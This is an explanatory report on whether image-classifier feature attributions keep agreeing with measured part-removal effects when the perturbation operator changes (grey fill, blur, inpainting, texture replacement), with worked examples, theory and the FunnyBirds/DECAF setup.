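# Do feature attributions hold up when the intervention changes? Testing explanation methods on held-out perturbation operators

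## What a transfer test measures

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much that part matters to a model's output. In an image, the parts may be pixels, square patches or object parts such as a beak or a wing. In text, they are usually tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Researchers use attributions to find out, for example, whether a classifier recognises a duck by its plumage or by the water around it. Dozens of procedures produce such scores, and they often disagree, so the scores need to be checked against the model. Researchers commonly do this with an intervention, in which they remove one part of the input, run the model again and record how much its output changes.

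Most models need a value in every input position (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, *Explaining by Removing*, 2020), so removing a part means putting something in its place. The intervention operator is the fixed rule for what goes there, such as painting the part grey, blurring it, or filling it in from the surroundings. Many attribution methods already contain a rule of this kind, and a check that uses the same rule partly repeats the method's own measurement. A transfer test changes the rule, which can greatly affect the result. On synthetic bird images, Lei You (2026) found in *DECAF* that the size of the output change after removing a part had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the effects of that same removal, but only 0.32 with the effects of inpainting and texture replacement.

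### From one effect to a correlation

Write q(x) for the model's score on input x, usually the probability of one class or its logit (the raw value before conversion to a probability). Let Tₖx be the same input after operator T has altered part k. The effect of part k is

gₖ = q(x) − q(Tₖx).

A positive effect means that removing the part lowered the score. The intervention target is the set of effects for all the parts of one input under one operator. An attribution does well if it ranks the parts in the same order as their effects.

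"Target" is a safer word than "truth" here. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth), which introduced the synthetic birds, treats such effects as estimates of ground-truth importance, but states that this assumes a hypothetical simplified model that processes each part separately. Real networks may not work that way. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, removing either one alone barely changes the score, so both look unimportant.

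Transfer is how well an attribution's agreement with measured effects holds up when the operator changes from A to B. The test computes the attribution, using A wherever the method needs an operator, and then keeps it fixed. It measures the effect of every part under both A and B, on the same images and the same model. If the attribution scores pixels and the target concerns larger parts, the test sums the scores inside each part, as Hesse and colleagues suggest for heat maps. It then correlates the attribution with the effects under A (the matched evaluation) and with the effects under B (the held-out operator), averages each correlation over many images, and compares the two averages.

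A transfer test has to change only the removal rule and keep everything else fixed. Covert and colleagues describe 26 explanation methods by three independent choices: how the method removes features, what model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Changing the second or third choice can also reorder the parts, for example by switching q from a probability to a loss, or by replacing "remove one part at a time" with an average over many combinations of parts. If two of these choices change at once, nobody can tell which one caused a drop.

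Agreement in what follows is the Spearman rank correlation, which runs from −1 (exactly reversed order) through 0 to 1 (same order). For n parts without ties, with d the difference between a part's two ranks, it is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Take a bird with five parts and rank 1 for the most important:

| Part | Attribution rank | Effect rank under A | Effect rank under B | d² (attribution against B) |
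|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wings | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Feet | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Eyes | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Tail | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Under A, every difference is zero, so the correlation is 1.0. Under B, the squared differences sum to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

With five untied parts, Spearman's correlation can change only in steps of 0.1, because the sum of squared rank differences is always even and each increase of 2 lowers the correlation by 12/120. With sixteen parts, the steps shrink to about 0.003. High correlations are also likely to occur by chance with five parts, since 21 of the 120 possible orderings reach 0.6 or more against any given target. A correlation of 0.6 on one bird is therefore weak evidence, and the result has to rest on the average over several hundred birds.

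The example also shows that a score can drop even when the attribution is right about A. The attribution reproduced the A effects perfectly, so its 0.6 against B is the correlation between the two targets. The operators order the parts differently, and this disagreement formally limits how well any attribution can transfer.

Ranks also discard the size of effects. Effects of 0.40 and 0.39 count as one rank apart, just like effects of 0.40 and 0.01, so swapping two nearly equal effects can lower the correlation by 0.1. Published scores use different scales, too. The Single Deletion score of Hesse and colleagues halves the average Spearman correlation and adds 0.5, so a correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.8 and a correlation of 0 appears as 0.5.

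If removing a part raises the score, the part has a negative effect and belongs at the bottom of the list. An attribution that reports absolute sizes may put it at the top, and can then fall short of 1 even in a matched evaluation. This matters for the endpoint effect, which is the change in output between the intact input and the fully altered one. Its absolute size is "endpoint M", the score behind the 0.91 and 0.32 above. Lei You compares endpoint M with scores computed from a trajectory. The method starts the intact and altered images from the same uninformative state, reveals both in matched steps, and records the difference in output at each step. The last difference is the endpoint effect.

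### What each operator removes and what it adds

An ideal operator would remove the information in one part of the input and change nothing else. No fill for an ordinary photograph fully does this, so it helps to track separately the information it fails to remove and the information it adds.

*Evidence-RL* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, separates the effect of removing evidence from the artefacts of the replacement, for replacements made inside a network rather than on pixels. It writes a region's representation as h = b + e, where b is a baseline component that fits the context and e is the evidence that bears on the answer. The ideal replacement removes e and keeps b. Replacing the representation with zero removes both, which shifts the output by an extra −Jb, where J is the output's local sensitivity to the representation. Using the neighbourhood mean leaves a small offset δ, which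 adds an artefact Jδ, and using noise adds an artefact that varies from sample to sample. In practice the mean discriminated best, though by a modest margin, with an AUC of 0.669 against 0.641 for zero and 0.629 for noise (0.5 is chance).

The simplest operator on pixels is a constant fill, usually the dataset's mean colour, which is grey for ImageNet photographs. It removes all colour and texture inside the region but leaves the outline, and it adds a flat patch with hard edges that no training photograph contained. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and ran a classifier that had been right on 92.3% of the originals. It still named the bird correctly on 13.3% of the grey-filled images, 26.4% of the blurred ones, 8.9% of those filled by a generative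 inpainter and 4.4% of those filled with noise.

Accuracy is lowest with noise, but this doesn't show that noise is the best eraser. The bird's silhouette stays visible in noise, as it does in grey, and accuracy may have fallen partly because the classifier wasn't trained on such images. These images are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike the training data, so the model's output may reflect the alteration itself. Agarwal and Nguyen show how large this effect can be, using a photograph of a freight car. Covering a piece of the car with a grey square cut the class probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out irregular regions of the background, with the car still in view, cut it to 0.003. That larger drop is not good evidence that the background mattered more than the car.

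The constant that counts as neutral depends on the data. For handwritten digits, Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler reset pixels to the background value in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021), because filling with the dataset mean would mark the entire background as important.

Blurring adds the least foreign material, but it also removes the least, because it takes out fine texture and leaves broad shapes and colours. Covert and colleagues observe that it fails on large, smooth objects such as mountains, and that strictly speaking it removes nothing, because the blurred pixels still depend on the originals. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred whole photographs, the classifier's average confidence across 2,000 images was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess.

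Inpainting ignores a region's original content and fills it based on its surroundings. The classical algorithm in these tests comes from *An Image Inpainting Technique Based on the Fast Marching Method* (Telea, 2004). It works inward from the boundary of the hole, always filling the pixel closest to the original edge next. It estimates that pixel's value from the brightness and gradient of each known pixel within a small radius, usually three to ten pixels. The fill is a weighted average of these estimates, with more weight on neighbours that are close and that lie along the direction in which the filling advances. The pixel then counts as known, and the process repeats until the hole is filled. This removes thin scratches, but regions thicker than 10 to 15 pixels come out visibly blurred, as Telea acknowledges, so the operator replaces a large object part with a blur of the surrounding colours.

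A generative inpainter replaces this local averaging with a network that has learned what photographs look like, so its fills are far more realistic. But Popescu and colleagues point out that while crude fills produce false positives because the model reacts to the strange image, generative fills can produce false negatives because the new content correlates with the old. Given a bird's body and wings, the inpainter may well paint back a beak, and the beak's measured effect will then be near zero even if the classifier relied on it. An inpainter can also fail outright on a task outside its training. When Agarwal and Nguyen used theirs to fill in the missing background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery.

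Texture replacement completely covers the part with texture from elsewhere in the image, such as the background. The added texture is real image content, but it is in the wrong place. It can create a seam where it meets the rest of the animal, or make the animal look as if a notch has been cut out of it.

The cleanest operator removes a part from the scene itself and renders the image again, which nobody can do at scale with photographs. Hesse and colleagues generate their birds from a 3D model, so they can render the same bird without its beak, feet, wings, eyes or tail, revealing whatever was behind the missing part. They also include birds with missing parts in the training set, labelled with every species that the remaining parts would fit, so a bird without a beak is an ordinary input for the classifier.

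Two papers that both report "deletion" scores may have run different interventions, because the term refers to several of these operators. It means re-rendering the scene in the FunnyBirds protocol, but overwriting pixels with a constant in most work on photographs.

### What the standard methods have built in

Occlusion is the simplest attribution method. It slides a grey square across the image and records how far the class probability falls at each position. Agarwal and Nguyen use a square of 29 by 29 pixels and move it three pixels at a time, which gives a 66 by 66 map that they enlarge to the size of the image. Some papers list the fill as zero and others as grey, but these are equivalent because zero is the mean colour after the usual preprocessing. The score is gₖ for grey fill, so a matched evaluation on the same squares gives a correlation of 1 by construction and is uninformative.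 Agarwal and Nguyen also built a version that fills each square with an inpainter and changes nothing else, so the operator is a replaceable setting of the method.

*RISE* (2018) hides many regions at once. It multiplies the image by each of hundreds or thousands of random soft masks, which pushes the hidden regions towards zero, and runs the model on each result. It then weights each mask by the model's output, as *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes, and a pixel's score is the average output over the masks that kept it. The fill is zero, as in occlusion. But every query hides much of the image, so RISE scores may not match the effects of hiding a single part, even when the fill is the same.

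KernelSHAP, introduced in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), estimates Shapley values from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its weighted average contribution to the output when it is added to each subset of the other features. Exact computation is intractable for more than a few features, so KernelSHAP samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) traces this approach to LIME, an earlier method that also explains a prediction with a local linear fit. By default, KernelSHAP replaces absent features with values drawn from other data, without regard to the features that remain. Users can substitute a different rule, and often do with images, so the method's name alone doesn't identify the operator used. In Lei You's ImageNet comparison, KernelSHAP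 queries the same patch deletion that defines the target, and Lei You lists it separately from the general-purpose methods for that reason.

Integrated gradients uses a baseline instead of a removal step. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines the method along a straight line from a baseline input x′, commonly a black image, to the actual input x. The method averages the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel along this line, then multiplies that average by the pixel's difference from its baseline value, xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The scores add up to q(x) − q(x′). With a black baseline, the multiplication gives any black pixel a score of zero, however much the model depends on it. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrates this on ImageNet photographs, where a black beak gets a score of zero. The images along the line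 from a black baseline are dimmed copies of the whole photograph, so none of them shows it with just one part missing.

DeepLIFT also needs a reference input. It compares each neuron's activation on the actual input with its activation on the reference, then passes the difference in the output back through the layers to the pixels. This takes a single backward pass, and the contributions sum to the difference between the two outputs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which sets out the method's rules, uses all zeros as the reference for handwritten digits because their background is zero, and recommends trying several references in some cases. It also notes that multiplying the gradient by the input, a common shortcut, implicitly assumes a reference of zeros.

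SmoothGrad adds random noise to the whole image many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. It uses no reference and removes nothing, and its only comparable setting is the strength of the noise. The average measures the model's sensitivity to small changes near the original image rather than the effect of removing part of it.

So "matched" is a matter of degree. Grey-square occlusion fully matches a test that uses the same grey squares. Integrated gradients with a black baseline only partly matches a test that paints parts of the image black. Both use black as the end state, but integrated gradients follows a gradual path between the whole image and black, while the test replaces parts directly. SmoothGrad matches no removal operator, not even noise fill, because it adds noise to the whole image instead of replacing parts with noise. Matched and held-out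 scores are therefore easiest to compare for methods that include a removal rule.

### Four things that can be held out

In machine learning, "held-out" normally describes data not used in training. Papers on explanation use the word for at least four things, and a method can pass a test on one of them but fail on another.

Held-out images are new pictures perturbed with the original operator. They show whether an explainer trained or tuned on one set of photographs works on others. Held-out masks cover new regions, or new combinations of regions, with the same fill. For example, an explainer trained on grey squares is tested on grey circles. A held-out model is a network that wasn't used to fit the method. Lei You also runs a test of this kind, training a predictor of model behaviour on all but one family of network architectures and testing it on the remaining family.

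This report is about held-out operators because the other three tests can miss the problem that motivates it. Suppose a classifier reacts to grey patches themselves. It will react to them in new photographs and in new shapes, and a second classifier with similar training may well do the same. An attribution that captures this reaction, and little about the birds, would do well in all three tests. Only a different fill could expose the problem, and only if the classifier does not react to that fill in the same way.

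The label "held-out" is unreliable on its own. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of components in a visual model, uses "held-out mean" for one kind of replacement value. You calls the part-removal effects in one photograph benchmark "held-out", although several of the methods compared there remove those same parts.

An operator also loses its held-out status easily. If a researcher tries ten baselines for integrated gradients and keeps the one that agrees best with inpainting effects, inpainting is no longer a held-out test because it was used to select the explanation. A held-out operator can also be similar to the one used to build the explanation. Testing a blur-based explanation with Telea's inpainting algorithm meets the definition of a held-out test, but on a part thicker than 15 pixels, Telea's algorithm also produces a blur, made from the part's surroundings. Good agreement there would be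 weaker evidence of transfer than the same agreement after a switch from blurring to a re-rendered scene.

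## What theory says about transfer

Transfer is perfect when two conditions hold. First, the model's score is additive, so each part contributes its own amount regardless of the others:

q(x) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₙ(xₙ).

If operator A replaces part k with the value aₖ, the effect of that part is hₖ(xₖ) − hₖ(aₖ), whatever happens to the other parts. Occlusion and Shapley values therefore give identical scores when they use the same fill. If operators A and B also put the parts' effects in the same order, an attribution that reproduces the effects under A has a rank correlation of 1 with the effects under B.

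Additivity doesn't guarantee the second condition. For example, the model q = 3x₁ + x₂² scores 7 at the input (1, 2). Setting one feature at a time to 0 lowers the score by 3 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, so x₂ matters more. Replacing each feature with half its value, 0.5 and 1, lowers the score by 1.5 and 3, which keeps the order. But replacing them with 0 and 1.5 lowers it by 3 and 1.75, so x₁ now matters more, even though the model and input haven't changed. The last replacement leaves x₂ close to its original value, much as an inpainter does when it restores most of a wing.

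This reversal doesn't depend on the squared term. With q = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at the same input, filling with zeros gives scores of 3 and 4, and filling with (0, 1.5) gives 3 and 1. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) states a general result for linear models. It uses the deletion metric, which removes features in the order of their scores and tracks how fast the output falls. If removal sets a feature to zero, the best attributions are occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. If removal adds random noise between 0 and 1, the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

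This is because zeroing a feature with weight wᵢ changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, while adding noise changes it by wᵢ times the noise. The average size of the change under noise is |wᵢ|/2, whatever the feature's value. In the linear example, noise changes the output by an average of 1.5 for the first feature and 1 for the second, while zeroing changes it by 3 and 4.

Interactions between parts don't cause reversals of this kind. When a test alters one part of a fixed input, the other parts stay the same, so the effect depends only on that part's original value and the fill that replaces it. Interactions matter when an attribution averages over many combinations of removed parts, as KernelSHAP does, but the test removes one part at a time.

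### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an attribution as a simple function that approximates the model around one input x₀. A neighbourhood, Z, is a probability distribution over altered versions of x₀. Each method searches a class G of simple functions, usually linear ones, for the function g with the smallest average loss over Z. The loss measures the gap between g and the model, and it is zero across the neighbourhood only if the two agree there. Eight common methods fit this description, including occlusion, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. To form its neighbourhood, occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero, while SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to all of them.

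A neighbourhood specifies the operator and also which parts of the input change together and how often. Switching from grey squares to inpainted ones changes the neighbourhood, but so does using two grey squares instead of one.

Write ℓ(q, g, x) for the loss at input x. The distance between the model and the class is

d(q, G) = min over g in G of max over x of ℓ(q, g, x),

which is the lowest worst-case loss that any function in G can achieve over all inputs. The theorem says that if an explanation g* from G has a loss of at most ε everywhere on one neighbourhood Z₁, there is always another neighbourhood Z₂ on which its worst loss is at least d(q, G).

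To prove it, let x_adv be the input where g* has its largest loss, and let Z₂ be the uniform distribution along the straight line from x₀ to x_adv. Since this line includes x_adv, the worst loss of g* on Z₂ equals its worst loss over all inputs. That loss can't be smaller than d(q, G), the lowest worst-case loss in G, because g* belongs to G. The proof doesn't use the fact that g* is accurate on Z₁.

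For example, let q = x² for inputs between −1 and 1, let G be the straight lines, and measure loss as absolute error. The best line is the horizontal one at 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.5, so d(q, G) = 0.5. Suppose we explain the model at x₀ = 0 with its tangent, g* = 0. The tangent is off by at most 0.01 within 0.1 of x₀. At x = 1 it is off by 1, which is more than d(q, G), so the interval from 0 to 1 is a neighbourhood of the kind the theorem guarantees.

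The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Z₂ comes from a search for the explanation's worst failure, and the proof does not show that inpainting, or any other operator a researcher would choose, reaches that failure. In the example, the tangent also does well on every other neighbourhood that stays within 0.1 of x₀. The theorem also concerns the size of errors rather than the order of scores. An attribution whose scores are all double the correct values can have a large loss even though its rank correlation with those values is 1.

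The bound is also uninformative when the model belongs to G, because d(q, G) = 0 and the theorem guarantees only that some loss is at least zero. Han and colleagues point out that one explanation can then be optimal on several neighbourhoods.

This is consistent with the linear reversal above, even though a linear explanation can match the model exactly there. A linear function with the weights (3, 2) correctly predicts the effect of any fill when given the fill's values. A transfer test, however, uses one list of scores for all fills, and the list (3, 2) ranks the features in the wrong order for zeroing. Han and colleagues found the same split between methods when they explained a linear regression of life expectancy. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient recovered the weights, while occlusion, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs.

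Another of their experiments gives better evidence about practical transfer than the theorem does, because it uses ordinary operators that weren't chosen adversarially. They explained a small neural network's predictions for 100 test points, using World Health Organization data with 20 features per observation. They then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, either setting them to zero or adding Gaussian noise, and measured how much the prediction moved. Occlusion, KernelSHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when noise was added. The pattern held for the highest-ranked features and for a second dataset, on home-equity loans. However, the experiment used small networks on tabular data, which is very different from inpainting photographs.

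An operator can miss a dependence entirely. Han and colleagues give periodic functions as an example, and a simple one is q = sin(πx) at x = 1. Setting x to 0 leaves the score at 0, so the feature looks irrelevant, but setting x to 0.5 raises the score to 1.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. This limit comes from the collinearity, so it applies even if the removal rule never changes.

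### The best attribution for a given set of perturbations

The no-free-lunch theorem says that an explanation must fail somewhere, but not how the best explanation changes with the operator. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, give a formula for this. Let I be the difference between the input and its altered version, so that the altered input is x − I. An attribution φ predicts that the score will fall by Iᵀφ, which multiplies each feature's score by the amount that feature moved and adds up the results. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

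E[(Iᵀφ − (q(x) − q(x − I)))²].

This is a quadratic function of φ, so its minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

E[I Iᵀ] φ = E[I (q(x) − q(x − I))].

If the matrix on the left has an inverse, the best attribution is

φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I (q(x) − q(x − I))].

This is ordinary least-squares regression without an intercept, with the perturbations as predictors and the drops in output as the outcome. Yeh and colleagues write the result in terms of integrated gradients, which is equivalent because the integrated gradient along I, multiplied by I, equals the drop in output.

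Applied to q = 3x₁ + x₂² at (1, 2), with one feature altered at a time, the formula gives:

| Perturbation | Drops in output | φ* |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | 3 and 4 | (3, 2) |
| Replace with 0 and 1.5 | 3 and 1.75 | (3, 3.5) |
| Reduce by a tiny step s | about 3s and 4s | close to (3, 4) |

Each entry of φ* is a rate per unit of change, and multiplying it by the distance its feature moved gives the drop. In the first two rows, x₂ ranks first by drop and x₁ first by rate under zeroing, while x₁ ranks first by drop and x₂ first by rate under the other fill. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two kinds of score separately for this reason.

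Several standard methods are solutions of the same formula for different perturbations. Changing one feature at a time by a tiny amount gives the gradient. Setting one feature at a time to zero and multiplying the result by the input gives occlusion. Zeroing random subsets of features with a particular weighting gives Shapley values. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method has the lowest infidelity. When random squares were removed from images of handwritten digits, the attribution fitted to those squares had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for KernelSHAP and 2.38 for the gradient. On KernelSHAP's own perturbations, KernelSHAP had the lowest infidelity.

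The best attribution stays the same in some cases. If the model is linear with weights w, every drop equals Iᵀw, and the formula returns w for any distribution whose matrix is invertible. If a test alters one feature at a time and always uses the same fill for a given feature, how often it picks each feature cancels out, so only the fills matter.

Curvature explains a further case. For a quadratic model with gradient ∇q and matrix of second derivatives H, the drop is Iᵀ∇q − ½IᵀHI, and so

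φ* = ∇q − ½ E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I (IᵀHI)].

The last expectation averages products of three perturbation values. It is zero when I and −I are equally likely, as with Gaussian noise centred on the input, and φ* is then the gradient at every noise level. A removal operator moves each feature only towards its fill, so the correction remains. For x₂ in the table, the correction is 4 − 2 = 2 for the zero fill and 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 for the other, which equals the distance moved in each case. For models that are close to quadratic, attributions should therefore transfer more easily between two noise operators than between two fills.

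The formula also does not always determine a ranking of the features. If every perturbation replaces the whole input with the same baseline and there are two or more features, the matrix has no inverse. The data then determine only the sum of the contributions, which must equal the total drop, and any division of that sum among the features is optimal.

Changing which features are replaced together can also change their ranking, even if the fills stay the same. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example from credit scoring. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's default score by 4, but only when both are present. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Replacing one factor at a time gives effects of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. Shapley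 values split the joint effect, giving 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so delinquency and inquiries move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. A test that compared Shapley scores with single replacements would therefore find poor agreement.

### Shared effects and operator-specific effects

A simple model shows how much agreement to expect between two operators. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any real network. Suppose the effect of part k under each operator is a shared content term plus a term specific to that operator:

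gₖ under A = cₖ + uₖ, and gₖ under B = cₖ + vₖ.

The content term c is the effect of losing the information in the part. The terms u and v cover everything else, such as hard edges, seams and incomplete removal. Assume that all three vary independently across parts, with variances C, U and V. The only thing the two effects have in common is c, so their covariance is C, and their correlation is

C / √((C + U)(C + V)).

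If all three variances are 1, the formula gives a Pearson correlation of 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. For normally distributed terms and many parts, the rank correlation is slightly lower, at 0.48.

An attribution that reproduces the effects under A exactly scores 1 in the matched evaluation and 0.5 under B. An attribution that recovers only the content term has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the effects of either operator. It therefore ranks below the first attribution in the matched evaluation but above it under the held-out operator.

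Averaging effects over operators improves transfer in this model because the operator-specific terms partly cancel. The average effect under A and B correlates at 0.58 with the effects under a held-out operator of the same kind, compared with 0.5 for A alone. Averaging four operators raises the correlation to 0.63, but it cannot exceed 0.71 however many operators are averaged, because the held-out operator's specific term remains.

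When U and V are equal and the terms are independent, the correlation between operators is exactly the content term's share of the variance. Real operators often violate independence. Grey fill and noise both leave a part's silhouette visible, so their operator-specific terms are probably positively correlated. If all variances are 1 and u and v have a covariance of 0.5, the correlation between operators rises from 0.5 to 0.75, though content still accounts for only half the variance. An inpainter that paints parts back causes the opposite error, because it cancels some of their content effect and lowers the correlation.

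### Why guarantees for new images don't cover new operators

Machine learning has a standard theory of how well something fitted to one sample works on another, and Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, extend it to explanations. They study systems that learn simple local functions from a finite set of examples. To score such a system, they take a real input, draw a second input near it, and measure how well the explanation built for the second predicts the model's output at the first. They call the average squared error the mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, although lower values are better. Their bound says that, with high probability,

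error on new inputs ≤ error on the training inputs + a complexity term.

The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the local functions and with a factor ρ, which measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. With m training inputs, ρ ranges from 1, when all neighbourhoods coincide, to √m, when none overlap. The flexibility measure typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so the bound is useful only if ρ grows more slowly than √m. Wider neighbourhoods reduce ρ, but they usually increase the error because each explanation has to cover a larger region.

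The neighbourhood rule is the same on both sides of this inequality, so the bound covers held-out images but gives no guarantee for a held-out operator. A standard change-of-distribution argument does not extend it between grey fill and inpainting. That argument requires a finite r such that each altered input is at most r times as likely under B as under A. The average squared error under B is then at most r times the error under A. But an inpainter almost never produces a flat grey square, so the two operators produce different images and no finite r exists.

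*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) avoids the problem by making the operator part of the definition. Given a replacement distribution Q, the attribution is the smallest set of features to keep such that replacing all the others with draws from Q changes the output by at most ε on average. A different Q defines a different attribution, so disagreement between the two isn't an error in either. Q can't depend on the image, so the definition doesn't cover inpainting.

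They then choose the model to suit the operator. A model is Q-robust if Q gives smaller sets, on average over inputs, than any other replacement distribution. Intuitively, replacing irrelevant regions, such as the sky behind a camel, doesn't affect such a model. In their main theorem, they prove that the attribution for the best possible classifier in this class recovers exactly the regions that carry information about the label, as long as that information isn't redundant. The condition fails, for example, when either the beak or the tail alone is enough to identify a bird. They conclude that the attribution misses the correct regions for models outside the class.

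Bhalla and colleagues call a model and an explanation "matched" when the model is Q-robust and the attribution is based on Q. The term doesn't describe the relation between an explanation and its test. Their result suggests that transfer can fail because the model isn't robust to one of the fills, even if the attribution method is sound. Their remedy is to retrain the model until it is. The resulting explanation strictly describes the retrained model, so its value for the original depends on how similar the two models remain.

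### Two readings of a failed transfer

When an attribution agrees with the effects under A but not with those under B, there are two possible interpretations. The first is that the explanation is wrong. There is one fact about how much the classifier relies on the beak, both operators measure it imperfectly, and the test with B revealed that the attribution had captured the peculiarities of A. The second is that nothing is wrong, because A and B correspond to different questions. How far the score falls when the beak turns grey and how far it falls when background texture covers the beak are separate facts about the model, and an attribution can be right about only one of them.

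A large drop can't come from the attribution alone. For any one input, let r_A and r_B be the attribution's rank correlations with the two sets of effects. The correlation between those two sets must lie within

r_A r_B ± √((1 − r_A²)(1 − r_B²)).

If an attribution's scores correlate with the model's responses to operator A at r_A = 0.9 and with its responses to operator B at r_B = 0.3, the correlation between the two sets of responses can be at most 0.69. The model itself must then have responded differently to the two operators. Calling the explanation wrong therefore also requires judging that A was the worse instrument, and the drop from 0.9 to 0.3 is not enough to establish that, since B might be the faulty one.

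Recent theory mostly supports the view that changing the perturbation changes the question. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that scores can't add up to the model's output without a reference point. A function that always returns 5 ignores every feature, so every score should be zero, yet the scores would have to sum to 5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes most attribution methods as computing quantities relative to a chosen reference distribution. Han and colleagues conclude that explanations fitted to different perturbations can each be accurate in their own domain and still disagree. *FlyHack* reports that agreement improved inside a model of fly vision when the attribution used the same replacement as the test.

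Shanklin and colleagues, who give the most careful treatment, distinguish three reasons why two tests of faithfulness might rank explanations differently. The tests may rest on rival concepts of faithfulness, specify one shared concept in different ways, or measure one fixed quantity with different instruments. They argue that most disagreement in the literature is about specification, because an attribution can be read as predicting how much the score will change, ranking the features, or only picking out the top few. But they leave open whether the choice of what replaces a removed feature is a matter of specification or of measurement, since that could depend on the setting. A transfer test varies this choice, so their argument doesn't settle which of the two explains a change in rankings.

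The intended use can sometimes determine which reference is appropriate. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should then be an approved applicant close to the cut-off, because the notice explains why the lender refused the loan rather than granting it. If the feature ranking changes when the reference is instead an applicant with an excellent record, that is not a defect here, since the notice does not concern that comparison.

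Yeh and colleagues tested a case where the operator closely matched the question. They trained one classifier to rely on a picture of an animal and another to rely on a caption beside it, then asked 16 people to tell from explanations which half each classifier used. People were right 88% of the time with attributions fitted to the removal of one half or the other, compared with 53% for integrated gradients and 47% for plain gradients.

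Most people who look at a heat map of a bird, however, want to know whether the classifier uses the beak, and they expect the answer to hold for any reasonable way of removing it, not only for covering it with a grey square. For that broader claim, failure under a held-out operator is evidence against the explanation. If researchers could always reply that the new operator corresponds to a different question, no result could count against an attribution. The reply is fair only if the explanation came with a narrower claim from the start, such as "these are the effects of grey fill".

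The broader claim requires something like the shared content term, and no theorem guarantees that a given model has one of useful size. Researchers can look for it by measuring the correlation between the operators' effects, without using attributions, and by adding a third operator. If inpainting and texture replacement agree with each other and grey fill disagrees with both, grey fill is the likelier source of artefacts. This evidence is also fallible, because operators can share a flaw. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, similarly warns that explanations can agree closely and "still be jointly wrong".

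## A controlled test with inpainting and texture replacement

In an August 2026 preprint, Lei You compared feature attributions on FunnyBirds images with the effects of two held-out operators, Telea's inpainting algorithm and background-texture replacement. The dataset's own re-rendered birds provide a cleaner comparison.

### The birds and their native test

Hesse and colleagues designed 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. They randomly chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as the species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert named the species correctly in 97.4% of the test images.

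The dataset's own test, which Lei You calls the native test, uses these re-rendered birds and measures how far the logit of the correct species falls when each part is removed. When Hesse and colleagues sum pixel scores over a part, they widen its outline slightly to include the edges. For training, they removed between zero and five parts at random from half of the images.

More than nine in ten single-part removals leave a bird that still fits just one species. For any species, 21 other combinations share four of its five parts, and each has a 49 in 2,591 chance of being one of the other species, so the average species has only 0.4 others that differ from it in a single part. The training label for a bird with one part removed is therefore usually still its species alone, and a perfectly trained classifier would stay certain after most removals. Real classifiers' logits do fall, and by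 different amounts for different parts, but the order of the five drops may depend on small differences that a different operator could easily change.

### How DECAF ranks the parts

DECAF (Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, And Fragility) computes a trajectory for the intact bird and the same bird with part k altered, then turns the trajectory into a score for that part.

The reveal runs from t = 0 to t = 1. In Lei You's main natural-image experiments, it starts from a blurred average of the pair, and each later stage mixes in more of the final images. The difference in output at stage t is

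r(t) = q(intact version at t) − q(altered version at t).

DECAF first compares the size of the endpoint effect, d = r(1), with a small threshold. If |d| is below the threshold, DECAF treats the part as having no final effect and counts every response along the way as fragility. Otherwise, it counts differences with the same sign as d as evidence and differences with the opposite sign as contradiction.

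Averaging over the stages gives E, C and F, which add up to the average of |r(t)|. DECAF ranks the parts by E, which, like M, drops the sign of the effect.

The following invented figures show how the ranking can differ from M's. The threshold is 0.02, the main value in Lei You's natural-image experiments. The averages use the trapezoidal rule, which weights the first and last of the five stages by 1/8 each and the other three by 1/4 each.

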